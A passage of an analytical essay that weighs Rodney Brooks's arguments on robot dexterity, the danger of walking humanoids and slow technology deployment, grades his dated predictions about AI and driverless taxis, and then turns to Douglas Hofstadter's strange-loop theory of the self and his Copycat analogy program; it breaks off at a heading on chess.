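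Simple grippers have survived because of cost as well as the difficulty of building better hands. As Moravec noted in 1984, an arm on an assembly line meets almost the same conditions over and over, so a cheap gripper made for one job is a better choice than an expensive hand that could do many. Factory owners arranged the work to suit the gripper and had little reason to pay for fingers. But this doesn't help the makers of humanoid robots, because they promise a machine that can take over a person's job without the work being rearranged.

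Brooks's own factory robots did not solve the problem either. Rethink's two-armed Baxter and one-armed Sawyer were safe to work beside, but they too had parallel jaws or suction cups for hands. Brooks told Guizzo and Ackerman in 2012 that Baxter would "sell like hotcakes", as they recall in *Rethink Robotics, Pioneer of Collaborative Robots, Shuts Down*. Rethink sold thousands of the two models, but fewer than it had expected. It closed on October 3, 2018, after raising nearly $150 million and after a planned sale of the company fell through, according to The Robot Report.

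ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* attributes Rethink's failure to designs that put safety and cost first and did not meet the needs of its target customers, small and medium-sized manufacturers. Meanwhile, Rethink's Danish competitor Universal Robots approached $250 million in revenue and hired more than 20 former Rethink employees. Universal's customers fitted its arms with the same simple kinds of gripper, so a lack of dexterity does not explain Rethink's failure, and that failure is not evidence that dexterity is hard.

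### The argument against learning from video

Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoid robots to do any manual job a person can do. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that its robot Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Both companies plan to train their robots end to end on recordings of people doing tasks. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Figure also plans to use first-person video of people at work.

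The hope rests on three earlier successes: speech-to-text, image labeling, and LLMs. Brooks accepts that end-to-end learning transformed all three. But he argues that each also depended on a front end, processing that engineers design and place before the part that learns.

Speech recognition software measures the signal from a microphone perhaps 16,000 times a second and boosts the high frequencies, which help to identify consonants. It cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements each, and calculates the strength of each frequency band in each frame. The network learns from the results. Engineers already knew which parts of the signal a listener needs because they had worked out much of this for the telephone system, where they had to fit many calls onto one wire and keep them all intelligible.

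Images arrive from a camera as a stream of numbers, which software arranges in a grid so that neighboring points in the scene are neighbors in the data. A convolutional network then applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it recognizes a cat in the lower left the same way as one at the top. Kunihiko Fukushima, who devised an early version in the 1970s, modeled it on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the brains of cats and monkeys. For LLMs, Brooks points to the tokenizer, which divides English into about 50,000 kinds of token, and to the embedding, which turns each token into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3).

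For generations, people have recorded and transmitted speech, pictures and writing in forms that others could understand at a different time and place. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it to someone else and play it back. Brooks concludes that companies that train robots on video are collecting the wrong data, because video shows where the fingers went but not what they felt or how hard they pressed.

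Some developers record people teleoperating robots, but this method has similar gaps. Brooks quotes a list of them by his colleague Benjie Holson. The operator usually has no sense of touch or of force at the wrist, can do little more than open and close the robot's fingers, and works to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimeters. This is good enough for folding towels, which is why so many demonstrations show that task. Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, or, for the robot, cleaning peanut butter off its own hand.

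Brooks also suspects that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a policy, which uses the current sensor readings to determine the robot's next action. People seem instead to follow a plan with stages, using touch to adjust each stage as they go. Brooks makes this point tentatively, and it is the weakest in the essay. A network with a memory of its earlier steps can track its place in a plan, and many robot policies already produce a short sequence of movements at a time.

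Brooks concludes from this that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he adds that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands after 2036. His claim about method is narrower than the essay's title suggests. When a reader proposed other kinds of sensors, he replied that he was not arguing against them, only against relying on ordinary cameras alone.

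### How much touch matters

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure. Nearly a third of them are in the five fingertips, about 1,000 in each, although the fingertips make up a small part of the hand's area. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* cites estimates of up to 241 touch fibers per square centimeter in the fingertips, compared with about 58 in the palm and 13 on the arms.

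*Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* describes four main types of these fibers. Two adapt quickly and signal changes, such as vibration or the feel of a fine texture. The other two adapt slowly and signal lasting stimuli, such as an edge or steady pressure, and one of these also tracks the direction of a force and the stretching of the skin. The quick ones can pick up the faint vibration of an object that has just started to slip, in time for the hand to tighten its grip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors, which detect how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling. A parallel-jaw gripper has one degree of freedom, or independent way to move, whereas the human hand has 27, according to *Bioengineered Interfaces for Peripheral Nerve Sensory Restoration*.

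Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she tries again after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, gets hold of a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round and lights it. The whole attempt takes about four times as long.

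A reader named Oliver, who works on robot manipulation, commented on the essay that he agreed with Brooks about humanoids in general but did not think the videos proved the point. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she needed only about 20 seconds to find a way of managing without it, and he expected her to become about as good as before with practice. His own group had built a soft hand that manipulated objects for long periods without sensors, because its fingers bent to fit whatever they held.

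He is right about the videos, which show one person making one attempt under each condition and measure the effect of a sudden loss of touch. A robot that has never had touch would learn other methods from the start. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He also gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects there apart and pulling out the right one. Practice cannot replace touch in that task, and a camera outside the bag cannot help.

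### Does learning need a front end?

Newer systems have removed much of the engineering that Brooks describes. In 2020, researchers at Google published the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and feeds them to the same kind of network that LLMs use, with no convolutional layers. It has to learn which patches are neighbors. Trained on about a million images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million it did as well or better. So convolutional layers, which copy the structure of an animal's visual system, reduced the amount of training data needed but were not essential.

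The same is true of sound and text, with some qualifications. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, also from 2020, learned its own way of processing raw sound waves and matched the best speech systems of its time, although OpenAI's Whisper went back to frequency bands two years later. Researchers at Google and Meta have trained language models directly on bytes, the units in which computers store text. These models performed nearly as well as models with tokenizers but were usually slower. Brooks also overstates the role of embeddings when he describes them as the product of a separate exercise before the main training. Developers of modern LLMs start embeddings at random values and train them together with the rest of the network.

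However, none of this gives a robot a sense of touch. The vision transformer still learns from photographs, wav2vec from audio recordings, and a byte-level model from text that people wrote for other people to read. In each case the recorded data already contained the information required for the task, and the later systems only omitted some of the processing. Engineers therefore probably don't have to copy human physiology before a network can learn, but Brooks can concede this because his argument requires only that a network cannot learn from information that nobody recorded.

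LLMs are a serious counterexample to that claim. They became fluent from text alone, which many people had expected to be impossible because people learn words by connecting them with things and feelings. One of the essay's readers pointed this out and asked why a robot could not become dexterous in the same way from enough video. Brooks admits in the essay that LLMs surprised him, and in his 1990 paper he had dismissed typed input and output as "not physically grounded".

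One difference between the two cases favors Brooks. An LLM is trained on examples of what it has to produce, which is text, but a robot has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. A network can work out some forces from video, for example from how far a sponge flattens, but a firm grip on a steel bolt looks the same as a loose one until the bolt slips. But a robot could learn the general course of a task from video and then find the right forces by practicing, as people do after watching someone else.

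Teleoperation is a rough test of which tasks a robot can do with cameras alone. Brooks reasons that if a listener can understand speech over a telephone line, the line carries everything needed to understand it. By the same reasoning, if an operator working only from the robot's camera feed can make it do a task, vision is sufficient for that task. Folding towels passes this test, but picking a match out of a box probably doesn't, at least with the robot hands of 2025.

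The missing recordings may also be a temporary problem. Brooks describes an experiment by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimeters from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements, its touch sensors record each contact, and the person feels some of the force at their joints. Brooks considers this a step beyond video but far from capturing everything a hand feels. His argument is strong against a particular way of training robots, but it gives little reason to forecast ten years rather than five for a company that starts collecting touch data.

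### Why large walking robots are dangerous

Brooks also objects that humanoid robots may hurt people when they fall. A person walks with springy legs. The Achilles tendon stores energy in each step and returns it in the next, and engineers have built simple mechanical walkers that go down a gentle slope without a motor. Most humanoid robots have stiff legs with powerful motors. Their software is designed to track the zero-moment point, the place on the ground where the forces on the robot don't tend to tip it over, and keep it under the feet. If the robot starts to tip, the motors quickly put a lot of energy into the legs to correct it.

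When the correction works, the legs push against the ground and lose the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. When it fails, the robot falls with its metal legs moving fast, and they can injure anyone they hit. One reader suggested cutting power to the motors as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks answered that the legs are already moving by then, so cutting the power would be like letting go of a falling axe.

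Brooks uses a scaling argument to show that a full-size robot is much more dangerous than people who have stood beside a half-size one may expect. If every length in a robot grows by a factor *s*, its volume and therefore its mass grow by *s*³. He concludes that it needs *s*³ times as much energy for the same movements, or about 3.4 times as much for a robot 50% taller and 8 times as much for one twice as tall. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only by *s*², so a larger robot also needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass.

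Brooks probably underestimates the increase. He uses *F* = *ma* to get from force to energy, but energy is force multiplied by distance, and a leg twice as long also swings through twice the distance. With the same acceleration, the energy therefore grows by a factor of *s*⁴. The energy of the fall grows at the same rate, because a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, which gives 16 times the energy rather than 8. Lighter materials would reduce all these figures.

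Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot. He expects regulators not to allow these robots to work among people until somebody invents a safer way for them to walk. This would rule out care of the elderly in their homes, where a robot would have to support a person's weight. A commenter writing as one of the makers of the humanoid Digit replied that a fenced-off work area is normal in robotics, and that a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave it was conservative. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon.

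The danger comes from legs, which a robot can do without. Brooks himself predicts that in fifteen years people will call plenty of robots humanoid, though many will have wheels instead of feet and grippers instead of hands.

### From dexterity to AGI

The dexterity essay is about robots, and its conclusions stop there. Someone who wants to use it against early AGI has to add a premise:

1. Machines will not match human dexterity for a long time.
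2. A machine cannot be an AGI unless it matches human dexterity.
3. Therefore AGI is a long way off.

The added premise, that an AGI must be dexterous, depends on how AGI is defined, so evidence about grippers or fingertips can't support it. The premise is true if AGI must do all economically valuable work, but not if AGI means only work at a computer.

It could also be true for a deeper reason, if a machine could not learn to think well without learning to handle things. Brooks does not say this in the dexterity essay. His closest claim is the physical grounding hypothesis of 1990, which he presented as the foundation of intelligence in general. But that hypothesis requires only sensors and some way of acting on the world. The robot Allen had wheels and sonar but no hands, and Brooks counted it as a step in the right direction. Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not imply that a machine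 needs human fingers to be intelligent.

If anything, Moravec's paradox counts against Brooks's argument, because it suggests that AI could design its own successor while people still have to do manual work. Erdil infers from the paradox that AI will automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, and much of software engineering before it can replace car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. In 1991 Moravec likewise expected ordinary AI programs to become "quite superhuman" at reasoning while robots were still slowly acquiring the perception and movement of animals.

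## Brooks's argument from slow deployment, and his own record

Brooks's second argument applies to chatbots as well as robots. He thinks people keep making the same few mistakes when they judge how fast new technologies will develop and spread. Since 2018 he has also published dated forecasts of his own, so others can check how well he avoids those mistakes.

### Seven errors

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) lists forgetting Amara's law as one mistake. The futurist Roy Amara remarked that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely, nearly canceled the program several times, and generally accepted it only in the early 2000s. GPS now helps keep the country's electrical grid running.

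Another mistake is to imagine a future technology as magic. If Isaac Newton had been handed an iPhone, he could not have guessed that it needs recharging or that it can't turn lead into gold. People who know equally little about AGI can credit it with any power they like. Words such as "learn" also mislead people, because they cover many different abilities in a person and usually only one narrow ability in a machine. And people imagine AGI arriving, as it does in films, in a world that is otherwise unchanged. Brooks expects many less capable machines to come first, giving people time to adapt.

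The other three errors bear most directly on forecasts of AGI. The first is to infer a machine's general competence from its success at one task, as we reasonably do with people. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can probably also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. In 2017, software could label the photograph but could not answer either question.

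The example is out of date, since chatbots that accept images can now answer both questions, but the principle has held up better. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems and fails most of AutomationBench, a gap that would be very odd in a person. The principle also applies to failures, however. When Brooks first used ChatGPT, he asked it for help adapting a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to a new Apple chip. Its detailed instructions relied on functions that did not exist. This failure was poor evidence of how useful LLMs would be to programmers, and by January 2026 Brooks was praising the "real progress" of coding assistants.

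He made a similar misjudgment in the 2017 essay. To show that the singularity was remote, he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This was true at the time, but LLMs were writing useful programs within about five years.

The next error is to assume that exponential growth will continue. Brooks accepts that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted for fifty years. It worked because a circuit only has to detect whether a charge is present, and it can still do that after the number of electrons is halved again and again, until quantum effects interfere. He says such a trend may fail because it reaches a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because it was never exponential.

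His example is the iPod. When he ran a laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors that the storage in a $400 model had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once a player could hold anyone's whole music collection. MIT Technology Review's shorter version of the essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, dates the first three capacities a year earlier and has no figure for 2005. By those dates, storage doubled every 15 months on average, and the same extrapolation gives about 41,000 gigabytes for 2017, still 160 times what the iPhone had.

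Brooks thinks AI progress was never exponential. He called the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "an isolated event", and said that no law determines how often such events happen. METR's measurements are evidence against this view, because the time horizon kept doubling from 2019 through several changes in how developers trained their models. However, nobody can explain that trend the way Brooks explains Moore's law, so it is harder to say when it will end. Customers are unlikely to end it as they did with the iPod, whose storage stopped growing once it could hold most people's music collections. Most employers would rather have a system that can do a month's work than one that can do a week's.

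The last error is to expect fast deployment. Programmers can send a new version of a website to all its users within an hour at almost no cost, and Brooks thinks this misleads them about how quickly other things change. Many cars sold in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, which came out in 1968 to replace electrical relays, and engineers still program them as if they were networks of relays. A leading manufacturer told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

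### Four time scales

Amara's law does not define how long the short run lasts. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post of August 2026, Brooks wrote that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of neurons in 1943. A version recognizable in today's networks became established in 1960, neural networks overtook other methods of labeling images in 2012, and LLMs followed about ten years later. Once an idea works well in the laboratory, there is often a gold rush, with major improvements every six months or so.

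Hype spreads even faster. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents, but a year later nearly every bus that advertised AI had an ad for agents.

Software takes 20 years or more to deploy at scale, and hardware takes longer. The free operating system Linux dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. A technology needs more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy, as domestic electricity, air travel and container shipping did.

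Brooks thinks people are wrong to jump from one of these scales to another, as when they see improvements every six months in the laboratory and expect the economy to change as quickly. The distinction is useful because it explains how AI systems could be improving as fast as METR reports while most workplaces change very little.

The durations are less convincing, because he gives only a few examples of each and chooses the start and end dates. Microsoft sold Linux's main competitor, so the date it accepted Linux is a late endpoint. LLMs took about 80 years to reach the release of ChatGPT if counted from McCulloch and Pitts, but only five if counted from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design they use.

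The same problem arises with cars. One of Brooks's readers wrote in 2017 that cars had replaced horses in less than two decades, and another wrote in 2026 that cars had taken 50 years to become commonplace. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and by the late 1920s more than half of American families owned a car. Reaching that level took about 40 years from Benz's patent, or about 20 from the Model T.

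The second reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people make it because they want to live at a special time. That may well be why some people believe the cycles are getting shorter, but it isn't evidence about whether they are.

Brooks's best example is loop closing, a method he worked on himself. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recalls inventing it in 1985, independently of two researchers in Toulouse. A robot that makes a map as it moves gradually loses track of its exact position. With loop closing, when it recognizes a place it has been before, it can calculate how far its estimate has drifted and correct the positions it recorded on the way. Hundreds of people worked on the method, but it took about thirty years to become practical. Making maps from camera images also had to wait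 for cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers were producing in large numbers for deep learning. If a missing part causes much of the delay, an invention that runs on equipment people already own should spread faster.

### How quickly people have adopted AI

ChatGPT is the obvious counterexample to the claim that software takes 20 years to spread. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and in October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week, about a tenth of the world's population. Users already had phones and computers, the basic service was free, and they did not have to reorganize anything to try it.

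Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023, and 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau has since asked about AI use in any business function, and the share is higher but still a minority of firms. A firm can also count as a user if a few employees consult a chatbot, even if it hasn't redesigned its work around AI. Brooks was wrong about how fast individuals would adopt AI software, but he could still be right about how long companies will take to reorganize.

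However, slow deployment can delay AGI's effects on the economy, but not its invention. Factories can take decades to change, but a company that built AGI could use it for its own research immediately.

Only the time scale for research affects the date of AGI. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, Brooks's 10 to 20 years would start when somebody has it. If improved LLMs are enough, AI is already in the gold rush, and AGI could come much sooner. Brooks expects researchers to look for replacements for today's artificial neurons, which he considers extremely primitive, and doubts that a clear winner will emerge by 2036. But he does not show that AGI requires one.

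### Self-driving cars from 1987 to 2026

Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of slow deployment. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometers along a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon steered itself most of the way across the United States. Google began its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Brooks wrote in 2017 that real deployment could well come "four or five or six decades from 1987", which would be between 2027 and 2047.

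Car and technology companies were promising self-driving cars much sooner. Since 2017 Brooks has kept a chart of 20 predictions by executives. By January 2026 the dates of 18 had passed, and by his count none of the 20 had come true.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major US city. Brooks (2023) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that it had about 32 cars in San Francisco, which ran in good weather from about 10:30 p.m. to 5 a.m. His trips took twice as long as they would have with a human driver. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and closed it permanently in December 2024.

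Waymo has done much better. It reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. Brooks quotes an estimate that it had about 1,800 cars in August 2025, across San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It planned to add five more cities in 2026, and he expected it to succeed. In August 2026 he wrote that Waymo had a license for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, although a license does not show how many are on the road. Brooks (2026) also reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that its cars caused traffic jams lasting hours in the north of San Francisco on July 4.

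The cars also need human help. Waymo's software treats an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On December 20, 2025, when a power cut spread across San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

Thirty-nine years after Dickmanns's demonstration, driverless taxis are in service in a few American cities. That is close to the early end of Brooks's range, and his forecast was far better than the executives'.

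### The 2018 predictions

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone shows that it works. He promised to review his forecasts every January 1 until 2050, just after he turns 95. In his forecasts, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "by 2030" means no later than 2030, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

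The table lists his main forecasts about AI, robots and driverless taxis, with their status in mid-2026. Where he graded a forecast only with a color, the table follows his stated rule that a NET forecast is right if the event did not happen before the date.

| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | Outcome | Brooks's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, by 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 | Right |
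| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Fluent chatbots with limited memory | Too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, by 2040 | Better suction grippers, little progress with jointed hands | Open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration that he accepts | Right on the demonstration, products open |
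| A robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks only | Right, decided early |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demonstration that he finds plausible | Right, decided early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Not yet | Open |
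| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Not yet | Open |
| A driverless taxi service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Cruise's limited service in 2022 | Right |
| Such services in 10 major cities | NET 2025 | Waymo in five cities at the end of 2025 | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Waymo aiming for ten in 2026 | Right, decided early |
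| A driverless taxi service in one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | NET 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service came close by 2024 | "Hemming and hawing" |

Brooks concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well", and that overall he was slightly too optimistic.

A NET ("no earlier than") forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Someone who had written "NET 2100" beside every entry would have got nearly all of them right without any knowledge of robotics. Seventeen of Brooks's 18 forecasts about cars give no latest date, nor do 8 of his 14 about AI and robots. He partly allows for this by sometimes changing a forecast's mark to "too optimistic" when its NET date is long past and the event still has not happened. The forecasts were also riskier in 2018 than they seem now, because many companies were then promising driverless cars by about 2020.

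The forecasts with a latest date are a harder test. Across his three subjects (the third is human spaceflight), Brooks gave seven events a latest date after 2020. By his own marking, the next big thing in AI arrived in time, and so did an American rocket carrying people into orbit by 2021. A second American company launched people into orbit two years late, the conversational agent did not arrive in 2025, and weekly tourist flights to the edge of space will not start by 2026. The other two dates are still in the future. So he has been better at saying what would not happen soon than at saying when something would, and in all three misses he expected the event too early, which is the mistake he warns other people about.

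### Does Waymo count as driverless?

Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for developments that look like something he predicted would take longer but are not what the companies had promised. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032, but he did not count it because people can intervene.

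Brooks's first reason is that in 2018 "driverless" meant that nobody was driving from a distance either. He had already written in January 2019 that a driverless service meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent this condition to save his forecast. But Waymo's staff do not operate the cars in that sense. Brooks himself explains that they give occasional high-level instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and the car does the driving.

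The second reason is cost. The main attraction of driverless taxis was that companies would not have to pay drivers, and remote staff reduce the saving. Brooks writes that companies don't publish how often their cars need help, but that people believe it is every few miles. If a taxi averages 15 miles an hour and needs 30 seconds of a person's time every 5 miles, it uses 90 seconds of help an hour, so one person could look after as many as 40 cars. The real ratio would be lower, since requests don't arrive at regular intervals and the company needs spare staff for events like the power cut, but most of the driving labor would still be gone.

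Brooks also counts the customer service agents passengers can call and the gig workers who go out to close doors left open, but neither job involves driving. The original wording supports him better because it required the taxi to pick up and drop off anywhere. Waymo chooses where to collect him and often drops him some distance from his house.

He also applies the condition inconsistently. In 2026 he decided to accept services like Waymo's, despite their remote staff, for his forecast about 50 cities, because that forecast would still come true. If such services count there, they should count for the 2032 forecast too. His other three taxi forecasts would still be right, but the 2032 forecast would be about eight years too pessimistic, setting aside the problem with stopping places.

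### Other doubtful marks

Brooks's forecast about "the next big thing" deserves a lower mark than he gave it. He predicted something "beyond deep learning", but LLMs are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard. Read literally, the forecast is unresolved and has until 2027 to come true. He also said that researchers would already have published papers about the next big thing by 2018, and he counts the transformer paper as confirmation. Given how long he thinks research takes, that was a safe prediction. He readily admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date.

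Brooks was arguably too hard on himself over the conversational agent. In January 2024 he objected that ChatGPT remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. A month later OpenAI began adding a memory that carries over between conversations, and in 2025 it extended this to all of a user's past chats. In January 2026 Brooks still marked the forecast as too optimistic, partly because no system "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", which the 2018 wording did not require. His point about memory is stronger, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

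Brooks judged both the taxis and the chatbots by a stricter standard than the one in his original forecast. This suggests that he tends to underrate what machines have achieved. It does not look like vanity, because the stricter standard protected his record in one case and damaged it in the other. A tendency to underrate machines also matters more than vanity would for judging his views on AGI.

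The best check on Brooks's predictions would be to have several independent people grade them, as volunteers did for Kurzweil's, but nobody seems to have done this. Outside commentary has mostly repeated his own assessments. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) devoted separate blog posts to Brooks's predictions about AI and about cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) welcomed his sixth scorecard as a corrective to promoters' promises. It also quoted his warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", though none had arrived by late 2026.

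### Predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks added a new set of predictions in 2025, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects the successful quantum computers to simulate physical systems directly instead of running general programs. He thinks the success of driverless cars in the United States will depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and that whether they make a profit will depend on how often people have to intervene. He predicts that humanoid robots will still have poor hands and be unsafe to stand near when they walk. He also expects researchers to find several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner. He predicts that LLMs will need a lot of added machinery to keep them under control, and that the most useful ones will be those that can show which data led to an answer.

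Brooks's later predictions will be harder to grade than his 2018 set. His verdict on Waymo and Zoox's competitors, "no one else matters", can be tested, since a Tesla service in many cities without safety staff would refute it. But nobody can say exactly how bad a robot's hand must be to count as "pathetic".

None of the five, and none of the 2018 forecasts, gives a date for AGI. The closest forecasts are for a robot like a dog, which Brooks expects in 2048 or later, and a robot that understands its own existence and that of people as well as a six-year-old understands people, which he does not expect before 2050. Both could prove correct even if an AI system were doing most office work by 2030. Brooks's record is a good reason to trust him about how slowly robots and cars will spread, but it hardly tests his judgment on how soon a computer could do a person's intellectual work.

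## Hofstadter's doubts about the singularity before large language models

Hofstadter's doubts were about intellectual work itself. He thought a mind needs a sense of self and a large stock of flexible concepts, and that nobody knew how to build either. In his view, people who expected faster chips to produce both had badly underestimated the mind they wanted to copy.

### The self as a strange loop

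In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a strange loop occurs when someone moves up or down through the levels of a system and unexpectedly ends up back at the start. M. C. Escher drew two hands drawing each other. One of Bach's canons keeps rising in key until it returns to its starting key, an octave higher. The mathematician Kurt Gödel constructed a formula of arithmetic that, read through a code, states that it has no proof. Landsman (2007), reviewing Hofstadter's later book *I Am a Strange Loop*, describes the loop as the theme that unites all three men's work.

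Hofstadter believed that a self is also a strange loop. To survive, a brain has to represent what is around it, so it develops symbols, which are patterns of activity that stand for dogs, rain or other people. It also has to keep track of its own body and plans, so it develops a symbol for itself. That symbol influences what the person does, their actions change what they perceive, and their perceptions change the symbol. After years of this, "I" seems more real than anything else, although at the lowest level there are only neurons firing.

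Cass, who reviewed the 2007 book for IEEE Spectrum, says Hofstadter returned to the idea because he thought the rest of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had overshadowed it. Before writing *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* for Scientific American, the reviewer pointed a webcam at his own computer screen and saw a long corridor of screens inside screens. This loop doesn't create a self, because a camera has no concepts and can't recognize the corridor as a picture of anything.

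This theory allows for machine minds. Hofstadter told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008), in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following I am a Strange Loop*, that a soul is a pattern and "can be realized in different media". By "soul" he meant what it is like to be someone, not anything religious. He half-seriously proposed a unit for the size of a soul, the huneker. He also saw no sharp line between simulating a mind and having one. Though fascinated by Gödel, he never shared some philosophers' view that Gödel's theorem rules out machine minds.

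The theory also suggests that the difficult part is giving a program a rich set of concepts with which to understand itself or anything else. It is easy to make a program refer to itself, and programmers do so for fun by writing programs that print their own code, but these programs lack such concepts.

### Analogy and the Copycat program

According to a biographical note on the University of Colorado's L3D wiki (2007), Hofstadter wanted to know how physical activity can produce a conscious self, how people make analogies between situations, and how they come up with new ideas. Someone who calls a new scandal "another Watergate" makes an analogy by looking past the different names and places to something the two events share. In his view, recognizing an unfamiliar object as a chair is also a small act of analogy.

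To study this, he and his doctoral students built programs for tiny, artificial worlds. Copycat's world was the alphabet. Its puzzle about *xyz* has an easier version: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?

Nearly everyone answers *ijl*, but several other rules fit the example equally well. "Replace the last letter with *d*" gives *ijd*, "replace every *c* with *d*" leaves *ijk* unchanged, and "replace the whole string with *abd*" gives *abd*. There is no purely logical reason to prefer one of these answers. People prefer *ijl* because they see the *c* as the last letter of its string and the *d* as the next letter of the alphabet, and they carry those two roles over to the new string.

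If *ijk* is changed to *iijjkk*, rigidly applying the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" gives *iijjkl*, which looks wrong to most people. They prefer *iijjll*, which requires stretching "letter" to mean "group of identical letters". Hofstadter called concepts fluid if they can stretch in this way when a situation calls for it and otherwise keep their usual meaning.

Copycat had a network of concepts such as "last", "successor", "group" and "opposite", with distances between them that changed during a run. Many small pieces of code, picked partly at random, looked for relations among the letters. When one of them found two neighboring letters that were the same, the concept "sameness" became more active, and the program became more likely to look for other such pairs. A number called the temperature measured how poorly the relations found so far fitted together. At high temperatures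 the program explored almost at random. As the relations began to fit together, the temperature fell and the program settled on an answer. Different runs on the same problem could therefore produce different answers. On *ijk*, Copycat answered *ijl* almost every time and *ijd* now and then.

The program was ingenious, but it worked only with 26 letters and a few dozen concepts, and it had taken years to build. Hofstadter found this reassuring. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he loved laughing at the "hilariously unpredictable inflexibility" of his group's programs because it reminded him how subtle the human mind is. But the inflexibility mainly showed how hard it is to write fluid concepts into a program by hand. It didn't show whether a machine could learn them by training on huge amounts of data, which nobody had the computers to test in the 1990s.

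### The chess prediction

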